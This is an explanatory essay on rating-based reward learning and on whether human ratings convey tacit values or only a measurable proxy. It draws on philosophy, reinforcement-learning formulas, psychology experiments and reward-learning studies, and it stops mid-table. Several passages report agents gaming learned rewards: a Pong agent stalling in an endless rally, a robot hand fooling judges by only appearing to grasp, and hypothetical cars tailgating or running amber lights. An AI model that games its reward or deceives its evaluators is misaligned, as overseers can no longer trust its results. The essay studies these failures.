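# Do human ratings teach machines values people cannot put into words, or only a measurable proxy?

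## How ratings become an objective, and three things they might capture

Learning from ratings gives a machine an aim without anyone writing the aim down. People score what a program does, such as how it drives a car or moves a robot arm. A statistical model learns to predict their scores, and the program then practises until the model predicts high scores for what it does. Engineers use this method when they have no formula for good behaviour but expect people to recognise it. It is unclear whether the model has learned the standard people had in mind, their scores with the mistakes left in, or some measurable quantity that happened to rise and fall with the scores.

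Suppose a passenger rates a twenty-minute ride in a self-driving car 3 out of 10. When an engineer asks why, she mentions the braking, then takes it back because the car braked gently. Yesterday she gave a ride along the same road an 8, and she cannot explain that score either. But her scores are not random. If she took today's ride again, she would probably give it another 3, or perhaps a 4.

### Standards that people cannot state

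*The Tacit Dimension*, by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, usually without knowing how they do it. Polanyi had already proposed an explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the riding, and so knows those acts only through their joint result. The passenger may likewise attend to the ride as a whole while relying on sway, sound and timing that she never notices separately. A tacit value is a standard that people apply with some consistency but cannot fully state. The stated criteria are the part they can write down, as a rubric or a program.

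The word "cannot" is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay, raises the question of whether Polanyi meant that people cannot tell at a particular time or cannot ever tell. Polanyi allowed that later study may reveal some of what a person knew tacitly. He cites experiments in which people came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, yet named the wrong syllables when questioned. Once someone identified the right ones, the subjects could observe them easily.

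In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what keeps people from describing it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do and people cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society, and Collins sees no way to spell it out at present. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge people could describe if they made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins had seen much of this among physicists copying a new type of laser in the 1970s. The inductance of one lead mattered, and although it could be measured, the early builders did not necessarily know it was important. They got it right by copying the short leads of machines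 that worked.

So the engineer should ask more than one question. She could review the recording with the passenger, let the passenger suggest explanations, and test each one on further rides. If the passenger arrives at "it kept drifting towards the kerb", the standard was merely unstated. A standard is tacit only if the passenger still cannot state it after this effort. The engineer cannot tell the two apart from the ratings alone, because someone who has tried and failed to explain a 3 gives the same rating as someone who has not tried. When ratings teach a robot something the rater could have written down in an hour, the experiment shows that ratings saved labour but leaves open whether they conveyed a tacit value.

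### From scores to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses actions and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number assigned to each moment of the agent's behaviour. Normally a programmer writes the formula for that number. With rating feedback, people score or grade the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on those ratings, called the learned reward function, produces the number instead.

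White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the version on which much later research builds. A person watches a clip $\sigma$, one or two seconds long in their study, and puts it in one of $n$ classes numbered from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best). A neural network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ in the clip, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's predicted return:

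$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later moments count for a little less. White and colleagues then rescale the returns so that the lowest-scoring clip in the data gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Call the rescaled return $\tilde R$. Boundaries $\bar R_0=0\le\bar R_1\le\dots\le\bar R_n=1$ cut this range into the rating classes, and the probability that the person puts the clip in class $i$ is

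$$Q_\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-\bar R_i)(\tilde R-\bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde R-\bar R_j)(\tilde R-\bar R_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose two boundaries the return lies between, so that class is the most probable. The larger the constant $k$, the less noise the model allows for in people's labels.

Folding the passenger's ten-point scale into five classes puts her 3 in class 1, the second lowest. This example sets the class boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and $k$ at 30, as White and colleagues do in an illustration of their own. If the network gives her ride a rescaled return of 0.3, the formula yields a probability of about 62% for class 1, 19% each for classes 0 and 2, and 0.5% for class 3.

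Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all clips of $-\log Q_\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the class the person chose. For the passenger's ride the loss is 0.48, since she chose class 1. If she had chosen class 2, the loss would have been 1.68. For class 3 it would have been 5.28, which would have pushed the network strongly to raise its estimate. When the fit is good enough, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise $\hat r$.

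In practice the boundaries are unevenly spaced, because White and colleagues set them by how many clips the rater put in each class. If she put 10 clips out of 100 in the lowest class, the first boundary goes midway between the tenth and eleventh lowest predicted returns. A harsh rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries.

Comparisons are a close relative. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short clips and asked which was better. They modelled the answers with a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

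$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$. Only the difference between the two sums matters, as with the ratings of two chess players. A lead of 1 gives the clip with the higher sum a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training again fits the reward estimate by minimizing cross-entropy. Christiano and colleagues ran this process as a loop, in which the agent kept practising on the current reward estimate, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and each batch of answers updated the estimate.

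White and colleagues argue that a comparison carries only one bit of information and gives people no way to say that both clips are bad. The 20 participants in their user study were also faster with ratings, giving about 14 a minute against 8.7 comparisons. But the rescaling sets the best clip so far to 1 however poor it was, so the passenger's view that every ride was bad shows only in how many clips she put in each class.

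Both methods assume that a person has a hidden reward function and judges a clip by the sum of its moments. Christiano and colleagues note that leaving this sum undiscounted amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip. If one lurch near the end spoiled a passenger's whole ride, the network can fit her judgment only by assigning a very large penalty to that moment. The network also receives only the data that engineers record. If the log includes speed and steering but not sound, the network can learn a standard that depends on engine noise only indirectly, through other recorded data, if at all.

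Ratings also contain error. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted agreement never exceeds 95%, however large the difference between two clips. White and colleagues include error in $k$. Both treat mistakes as random, with no consistent direction. White and colleagues concede that attention and fatigue may make ratings drift over a session, but their formula has no term for that.

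### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that the cross-entropy loss treats the classes as unrelated labels, although a rating of 3 is nearer to 4 than to 1. They convert each rating to a number, add a regression term that penalises the squared distance between that number and the predicted return, and let training set the balance between the two terms. Their objection seems too strong against the 2024 model, whose ordered boundaries already penalise a distant miss more than a near one, as the passenger's figures show. The combined loss still did better than classification alone on six simulated control tasks, but a program generated all the ratings in that test from a known reward.

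Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, drop the boundaries. They draw one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by predicted return, and penalise the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. They use a smoothed form of ranking so that a network can be trained this way. They argue that the older loss can rule out the person's true reward function because it pulls every clip in a class towards the midpoint of that class, even though one of two rides rated "good" may be clearly better than the other.

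Kharyal and colleagues also tested the method on eight people, who rated clips of simulated robots. The number of rating classes each participant used ranged from 4 to 12, and participants often gave different ratings to clips that scored similarly under the simulator's built-in reward. The researchers take this as a sign that people's preferences go beyond that reward. It could equally be inconsistency, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

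A larger change is to replace the human rater with a model. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to grade clips of the agent based on a written description of the task. Since such a rater makes mistakes, they replaced cross-entropy with an absolute-error loss that tolerates wrong labels better, and they included clips from every rating class in each training batch. The agents learned well, in some tasks better than with the simulator's own sparse reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models specifically for rating, using 45,000 robot episodes with progress scores from 1 to 5.

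This substitution changes the question for tacit values. The machine rater grades against criteria stated in a sentence, and anything beyond them has to come from what the model absorbed in its own training. Its grades can also change with the wording of the sentence even when the meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the robot video fixed and reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. GPT-5.1 gave both failing and passing scores to the same video in 15% of cases when only the words changed, and in 30% when the rewrite described the goal instead of the action. Three other general-purpose models gave contradictory scores to more than half of the videos when the rewrite described the goal. Stronger models now exist, but size did not reliably help among those tested. The rate stayed below 12% for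 Lee and colleagues' models, which were trained on scored episodes.

*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that preferences derived from 1-to-5 scores sometimes contradict those people give in direct comparisons. If both came from a single hidden reward function, as the formulas assume, they should conflict only because of noise.

### Value, verdict or proxy

If the model predicts the passenger's scores for rides it wasn't trained on, it may have learned one of three things. The first is the value itself, which here is comfort by her own tacit standard. The second is her verdict, meaning what she would say on experiencing the ride, including errors due to the limits of what she can see, feel or remember. The third is a proxy, a measurable quantity that goes along with the value in the training data but is not the value. For rides, the obvious proxy is low jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration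 changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. For dividing money or food, the proxy would be how equal the shares are.

The model will put ordinary rides in nearly the same order whichever of the three it has learned. When a clumsy driver brakes hard, the jerk is high, the ride is uncomfortable, and the passenger notices and marks it down. A good driver brakes smoothly and gets an 8.

Kharyal and colleagues prove an exact version of this point, assuming that the person has a fixed reward function and rates without noise. Under those assumptions, a reward function minimises their loss if and only if it gives every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated one. They count this as a strength, because the set of reward functions that do this always includes the person's true one, and no other objective could shrink the set without further assumptions. But if each of the passenger's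 better-rated rides had less total jerk than each of her worse-rated ones, "minus jerk" is in the set too, and it fits as perfectly as comfort does. Real ratings are noisier and real proxies less exact, so a large sample will usually contain some rides on which the candidates disagree. The outcome then depends on how many such rides there are and how much they weigh in the loss.

However, training favors the raters' verdicts over the values behind them, because the labels are verdicts and the loss measures agreement with the labels. Random errors average out over many ratings, so the model can still learn the value, but errors that always go in the same direction remain. For example, raters who watch rides on video cannot feel a slow sway. If they all score swaying rides highly, a model that fits their ratings better will reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

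There may also be no value behind the ratings. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat feedback as a measurement that depends on the person's state (how tired they are, what they know), the interface, and the agent. They add that where people judge by subjective and perhaps inconsistent preferences, a true reward function might not exist. The passenger's steady scores are some evidence against that in her case, although a stable bias would also produce them.

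Polanyi noticed the same looseness in ordinary teaching. When a teacher defines a word by pointing at examples, the pupil has to make an intelligent effort to work out what it means, and if he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. Ratings also teach by example. A network that fits them has generalized from the examples in some way, but the loss does not determine which way.

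The three candidates are more likely to differ in cases unlike the rated ones. The training distribution is the range of situations and behaviours from which the rated examples came, and anything outside it is off-distribution. A new situation can be off-distribution, such as the first icy morning for a car whose passengers rated it only in summer. Training the agent can also take the model off-distribution, even on the same roads, because the agent searches for whatever the model scores highly and so moves away from the behaviour that people rated. For example, a car that has learned to avoid jerk might start coasting through junctions on a late amber light, because stopping would cause a jolt. No human driver in the data did this, so nobody rated it. The ride is bad by the passenger's own standard, because it frightens her, but excellent as measured by jerk, and the verdict she gives depends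 on whether she was looking up from her phone.

How far the agent strays depends partly on when people do the rating. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, because people soon judged its latest behaviour. Wu and colleagues gathered all their ratings early in training, when the agents still performed badly. The data can also be skewed from the start. Lee and colleagues used robot recordings that mostly showed successful demonstrations, so they had to create failed examples by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil or by cutting it off before the robot had finished.

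The usual check on a learned reward function is its accuracy on rated clips held back from training. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between this accuracy and how well the resulting agents performed. That is good evidence for tasks like theirs, where the simulator defines progress and can score any behaviour, but it applies to comfort and fairness only by analogy. The methods described here were tested mainly on simulated locomotion, video games and object handling, and for most of those tasks a program could already compute the right answer. Held-out rides come from the same drivers and roads as the training rides, so a model of jerk could score well on them and still send the car through the amber light, a failure researchers call reward misidentification.

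## The case that ratings reach values people cannot put into words

Not everyone expects the car to end up running amber lights. The hope behind much of the work on learned reward functions is that ratings pass on the passenger's whole standard, including the part she cannot explain. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. People reliably recognise good and bad instances of a value, provided they can see or feel enough of what happens.
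2. When people state the rule behind their judgements, the statement leaves out some of what they recognise.
3. A flexible learner can find the pattern in people's responses and continue it in cases that nobody rated.
4. So ratings give a learner something that a written specification omits.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Without its second half, that premise would be almost trivial, because a large neural network can fit nearly any set of ratings. The first two premises are about people, and psychologists can test them without building a machine.

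Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explicitly assume the third premise, that a learner can pick up a user's intentions accurately enough. They give two reasons. Most humans learn what other people want, and machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. They add that some intentions may have no precise formal statement, in which case learning is the only way to convey them.

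The cat-and-dog comparison is weaker than it looks because a photo classifier, unlike a learned reward function, usually has no agent searching for whatever it scores highly. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that current methods perform poorly outside the training distribution, but they say this is relevant to their assumption without contradicting it. They also give a short proof that if acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function must favour it. The proof doesn't show that any number of ratings would be enough to learn that function.

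### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues brought the argument into deep reinforcement learning. The first aim they listed was to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Demonstration is the obvious alternative to writing a formula for that behaviour, but it fails when the robot's body is too unlike a human's.

Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso and a single leg. After the researchers spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons, the robot could do one flip after another, landing upright each time. By then it had practiced for about 70 hours in simulation, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

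The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand. In mathematical notation it is

$$r=\omega\,(1+0.3\,h+0.1\,p+0.05\,v)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $p$ is the power its motors put into the joints and $v$ is its backward speed. The formula favours spinning backwards quickly, more so when the robot is high up. It has no term for landing or for how the leg moves between flips. It worked, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons.

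This comparison is the closest the 2017 work comes to testing whether a written rule loses something, but it is a weak test. The people who supplied the comparisons also judged the elegance by watching videos, with no outside judges or measurements. Another afternoon of work might have produced a formula with terms for a tucked leg and a soft landing. The result is better evidence that ratings save time, since an hour of watching videos achieved more than two hours of writing a formula.

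In a second example, Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro, which rewards overtaking. The agent stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The task is the same whatever the scenery, so something in the trained system depended on a feature irrelevant to the goal.

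The researchers could check the method more strictly on tasks with a known reward. In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. For a four-legged robot called Ant, training on human comparisons worked clearly better than training on artificial ones computed from the true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". The true reward already included a hand-made bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. People applied this criterion better than the program did, even though it was only two words long, which shows that a standard can be easy to put into words but hard to write as code.

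The experiments also show where the premises fail. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of the game Qbert, possibly because clips of a second or two are confusing to judge. People can recognise a value only if the clip is long enough to show it, and two seconds may be too short to show how a passenger feels about a twenty-minute ride. The third premise also ran into trouble when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. *Learning through human feedback*, the account of the project by its partner laboratory DeepMind, reports that agents could game the learned reward, and that one robot hand fooled its judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

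All of this evidence comes from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose them over scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons, especially for tasks like the backflip. Applying their results to ratings therefore requires an extra inference, which makes the first premise less certain.

### What followed

The method spread well beyond robots. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) described it as the predominant way of aligning large language models with human goals. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for control tasks still follow the 2017 set-up closely, adding ways to use fewer comparisons or to train the agent better. These additions have made the method more efficient, but they have not shown whether it conveys what people cannot put into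 words.

Muslimani and colleagues' own experiments bear on the second premise. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to write a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The participants were given the eight quantities that the reward would use and only had to choose weights that made it agree with an expert's choices between pairs of clips. Five worked without a score for overall agreement. They adjusted their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their rewards reached the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six saw such a score after each change, and their agents did so in 63%.

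A reward learned directly from 148 of the expert's comparisons reached 50% with the standard loss and 70% with a new one, although the difference could be chance. So learning did at least as well as skilled people who could describe the goal well but struggled to turn it into numbers. But the simulator's default handwritten reward reached 100%, which shows that a good rule existed and these participants didn't find it.

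The same researchers converted the ratings that Kharyal and colleagues had collected into comparisons, then used them to train reward functions for two simulated robots. The resulting agents scored well below agents trained on the built-in reward, averaging about 1,000 points on Hopper against 2,540. Preferences that the built-in reward doesn't capture could explain part of that gap, but so could poor learning.

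Their most realistic test used the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where they taught agents to drive aggressively or timidly. The researchers labelled the drives by measured indicators such as collisions and trips off the track, so the learner had only a stated criterion to recover, even though driving style sounds like a good candidate for a tacit value.

### What people say about their own judgements

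Psychology offers stronger support for the second premise. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot tell what influenced their judgements. When asked for a reason, people may rely on a theory about what usually causes such a reaction instead of remembering what happened in their own minds. Their explanation is still accurate if the theory happens to be right.

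In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's filthy crib, and the cut made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract. But 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the extract more moving. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same thing, so a stranger could have guessed most of what the readers gave as explanations.

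An engineer who builds a comfort rubric by interviewing passengers may likewise collect what people think ought to make a ride uncomfortable, with hard braking at the top, and she could have written that list herself. The best argument for ratings is that they don't depend on people's explanations, but this argument has limits. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also expect accurate reports when a cause is both obvious and plausible, so a passenger whom the seat belt has just caught will be right to blame the brakes.

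Giving reasons can also change the judgement itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams of varying quality that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the rankings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had given reasons.

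Wilson and Schooler then studied 243 students choosing university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups ended up further from expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute is similar to filling in a rubric. The researchers found that going through many attributes can make people's judgements more moderate, so they distinguish less between options. If that holds for rides, a passenger who scores braking, cornering and noise separately may give good and bad rides more similar marks than if she had scored her overall impression.

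The MIT Press Reader raises doubts about the jam study. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their ratings, so their reasons may have reflected only what they still remembered. Five people in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five is too few to be conclusive. Expert tasters also have a vocabulary for differences that students cannot name. If the experts could have explained their ratings, the students' untrained scores captured part of a standard that someone else could put into words.

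### Values without a complete rule

Psychologists have tested what people are able to put into words. Some philosophers go further and argue that no complete rule exists for moral and evaluative concepts, so nobody could state one. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can reduce a good person's view of how to live to a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case.

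McDowell disputes the objection that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even without knowing it. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to keep adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. The pupil's earlier answers gave no hint of this, and he could misread any rule the teacher quoted to correct him. People usually continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and McDowell thinks moral concepts also depend on this shared sense.

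In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Jonathan Dancy explains that rules don't cover every case because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to him, but not if he stole it from a library. Hard braking normally spoils a ride, but a passenger who has just seen a child step into the road is glad of it. An engineer who writes a rule against hard braking can add exceptions for children, dogs and a ball rolling out between parked cars, but it isn't clear where she could stop. A neural network doesn't have to give braking the same weight everywhere, so it can in principle learn from ratings how the value of braking depends on the situation.

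But McDowell's argument also casts doubt on the third premise. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he suggests that the things an evaluative concept covers may share no feature that an outsider could recognize without understanding the concern behind the concept. Such an outsider might know every past use of the word and still get the next one wrong. A reward function that receives only speeds, steering angles and distances might similarly fit every past rating and still score a new case wrongly.

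Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this line of thought in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argued that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be a mystery if the examples shared no pattern. Their view supports the case for ratings better than McDowell's does. If they are right, there is a pattern for a learner to find, though it may be too intricate for anyone to write down. The argument for ratings requires only that people cannot state the rule in practice. A network that had learned the value completely would itself be a kind of rule, but it would consist of millions of numbers that nobody could read as a rule.

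### Asking for more than a score

Arzberger and colleagues reach a similar view of values from feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what that person knows. They argue that what a value means in practice depends on the situation, and that it may be impossible to define that meaning in advance. They think current ratings and comparisons are too coarse to capture such values, even though their argument seems to support using ratings.

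A rater under acute stress who asks a language model for advice might prefer a sympathetic answer to a practical one. The data would include the preference but not the stress, so a model trained on them may treat it as a general preference for sympathy. Arzberger and colleagues propose "situated annotation", which would record the rater's situation and reasons along with each judgement. Developers would collect these annotations from paid annotators before release and from users afterwards, and might use games or interviews to help people express what they know tacitly. The researchers report no experiment on this proposal.

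Arzberger and colleagues want raters' reasons partly because earlier work found that asking for them makes annotation more reliable by forcing people to reflect. But in Wilson and Schooler's jam study, reflecting on reasons moved people away from expert judgement. Both findings could be true. Raters who have to explain themselves may give the same plausible reasons, and so agree more with one another while moving away from what they would otherwise have preferred. Asking for the score before the reason would help, though a passenger who knows the question is coming may start composing her answer during the ride.

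### Whether the judgements are any good

People can be wrong in their judgements as well as about their reasons. The stockings were identical, so everyone who picked a best pair was mistaken about quality. A learner trained on those choices could find a real pattern that no shopper had been able to state, a preference for whatever is on the right. This would fit the argument that ratings contain something a written specification omits, but what the learner picked up would be a bias.

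Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar effect in ratings of people. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Their ratings of his accent therefore depended partly on his warmth. A passenger's comfort score could likewise depend on how friendly the car's voice sounds.

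The first premise therefore needs its own evidence, and "reliably" has to mean more than "consistently". The jam study offers a little, since the students who gave no reasons agreed moderately well with the experts. But in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that expert opinion is open to question as a standard for what a student enjoys, and they used people's own later satisfaction instead.

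Researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two of them art prints and three humorous pictures. They asked 22 of the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. All the women then rated the posters, and each took one home. Of the 21 who had not given reasons, 20 chose an art print, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An average of 25 days later, the researchers telephoned to ask whether the women still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.26 for the others.

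The poster study is better evidence than the jam study that an unexplained preference can be sound, because the standard is each person's own later view. But the study was small, and the choice had little at stake. Both groups at first liked the posters they picked about equally, so a rating taken on the spot would not have revealed any problem. A comparable check for the car would be to ask the passenger some weeks later whether she still prefers the rides she scored highly, or to see which car she books again.

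### A smooth ride that frightens

Suppose a passenger takes two car rides with equally low jerk. The car passes parked lorries with a metre and a half to spare on the first ride and thirty centimetres on the second. She gives the first ride an 8 and the second a 3. When the engineer asks about the 3, the passenger says it was probably the braking.

If ratings convey tacit values, a reward function trained on her ratings should score the second ride low, even though she never mentioned fear. A rubric built from her explanation would give both rides the same high mark. An agent trained on the learned reward should also give up some smoothness, for instance by braking a little harder to wait for a wider gap.

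How impressive this would be depends on the training data. If the rated rides included close passes and the log recorded the distances, then giving another close pass a low score takes little more than fitting the data. The strong form of the view also predicts that the reward function will give a low score to coasting through a late amber light, even if no rated ride included one, because that is frightening too. The two events look quite different in a log of speeds and distances, but the passenger dislikes both without having to learn each separately. If the reward function needed new low ratings for lorries, then for amber lights and then for cyclists, it would be learning her reactions one situation at a time, without the standard that connects them.

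## The case that learners settle on a measurable proxy

A learner that has settled on a proxy hasn't learned the passenger's reactions, even one situation at a time. The case for expecting this is that ratings fix scores only for the rides people rated. Many scoring functions give the same scores to those rides but different scores to others, and training tends to push an agent towards the rides where the scores differ.

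### Three rides and two formulas

Suppose the passenger rates three rides in traffic, A, B and C. Besides jerk, the log records the car's following gap, which is the number of seconds it would take to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now.

| Ride | Jerk (m/s³) | Gap (s) | Her rating | 12 − 3 × jerk | 3 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
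| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | none | 9 | 1.5 |

The jerk formula and the gap formula both fit her ratings exactly. So does any weighted average of the two, which means infinitely many functions fit, even without counting curved ones. Ten thousand more rides would not help tell the two formulas apart if the gap shrank by a second every time the jerk went up by one.

Ride D is as smooth as ride A but leaves a gap of half a second, or about 15 metres at motorway speed, so the jerk formula gives it a 9 and the gap formula a 1.5. An agent trained on the jerk formula may learn to tailgate smoothly, as in ride D, because when the car ahead slows a little, the smoothest response is to do nothing and let the gap close, and the formula doesn't penalise that. The gap formula is no better as a target. An agent trained on it could stay ten seconds behind the traffic and score 30 on a ten-point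 scale, however roughly it braked to get there.

If the passenger also gave a 5 to a ride with a jerk of 1 and a gap of 1 second, both formulas would be wrong, and the only weighted average that still fit all the ratings would be 4 − jerk + 2 × gap. Real drivers do sometimes follow closely and smoothly, so the example without this rating favours the sceptic more than most real data would.

### How much ratings leave open

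In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the true reward function would remain with unlimited data. For tasks with a finite number of states and actions, they asked which changes to that function would leave the data unchanged.

The closest case to rating feedback is a learner that receives the exact total reward for every possible run from the start of the task. Such a learner could not detect two kinds of change to the reward. The first is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. These additions cancel over a whole run if $\Phi$ is zero at the start, and they never change which behaviour is best. The second is any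 change to the reward for events that no run can reach.

This result counts against a crude version of the sceptic's argument, which holds that ratings are inherently ambiguous. If a perfectly consistent passenger rated every possible ride, the engineer would have a reward function good enough to train a car for the same roads. The three-ride example is ambiguous because she left other rides unrated.

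Comparisons can narrow down the reward even further. If people compared all possible clips, however short, and made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the data would determine the reward for every event that can happen. The mistakes help because how often people pick the worse clip shows how close the two clips are in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on infinite data and on mistakes of precisely this form, neither of which an engineer can count on.

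The unreachable events matter as soon as the car goes somewhere new. Ratings from summer rides, for instance, don't constrain the reward for sliding on ice. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the states in training and in use are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examined how neural networks assign rewards in situations that the comparisons hardly cover. In one task, an agent in a small simulated world with two rooms earned reward for staying in the inner one. The agents that supplied the clips mostly stayed there, so the comparisons hardly covered the outer room, and the networks sometimes gave spots in it higher rewards than any in the inner room. The researchers then froze each learned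 reward function and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some of the new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero.

McKinney and colleagues found a similar problem with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The longer the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse new agents did when trained on the same reward function. The researchers suspect that the comparisons had come to show almost only good running, which gave new agents little guidance.

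These failures show that the unrated region is dangerous, but not that a learner settles on a proxy. The false rewards in the outer room were largely arbitrary, and averaging five networks was enough to stop the new agents from performing worse than the old ones. A proxy such as low jerk would be harder to remove by averaging, because every network trained on the same rides could learn it.

### The spoon behind the head

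*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of reward misidentification, in which a learned reward function is accurate when tested but trains an agent that performs poorly.

The researchers used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task came with a reward formula, which the researchers used to train an expert agent. They added different amounts of random noise to the agent's actions to get runs of varying quality, then used the same formula to decide which of two runs was better.

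Each reward function in the main test learned from 52,326 comparisons. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, which suggests that the comparisons covered every possible pairing of a few hundred runs. The comparisons for the accuracy test came from 60 separate runs.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
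|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

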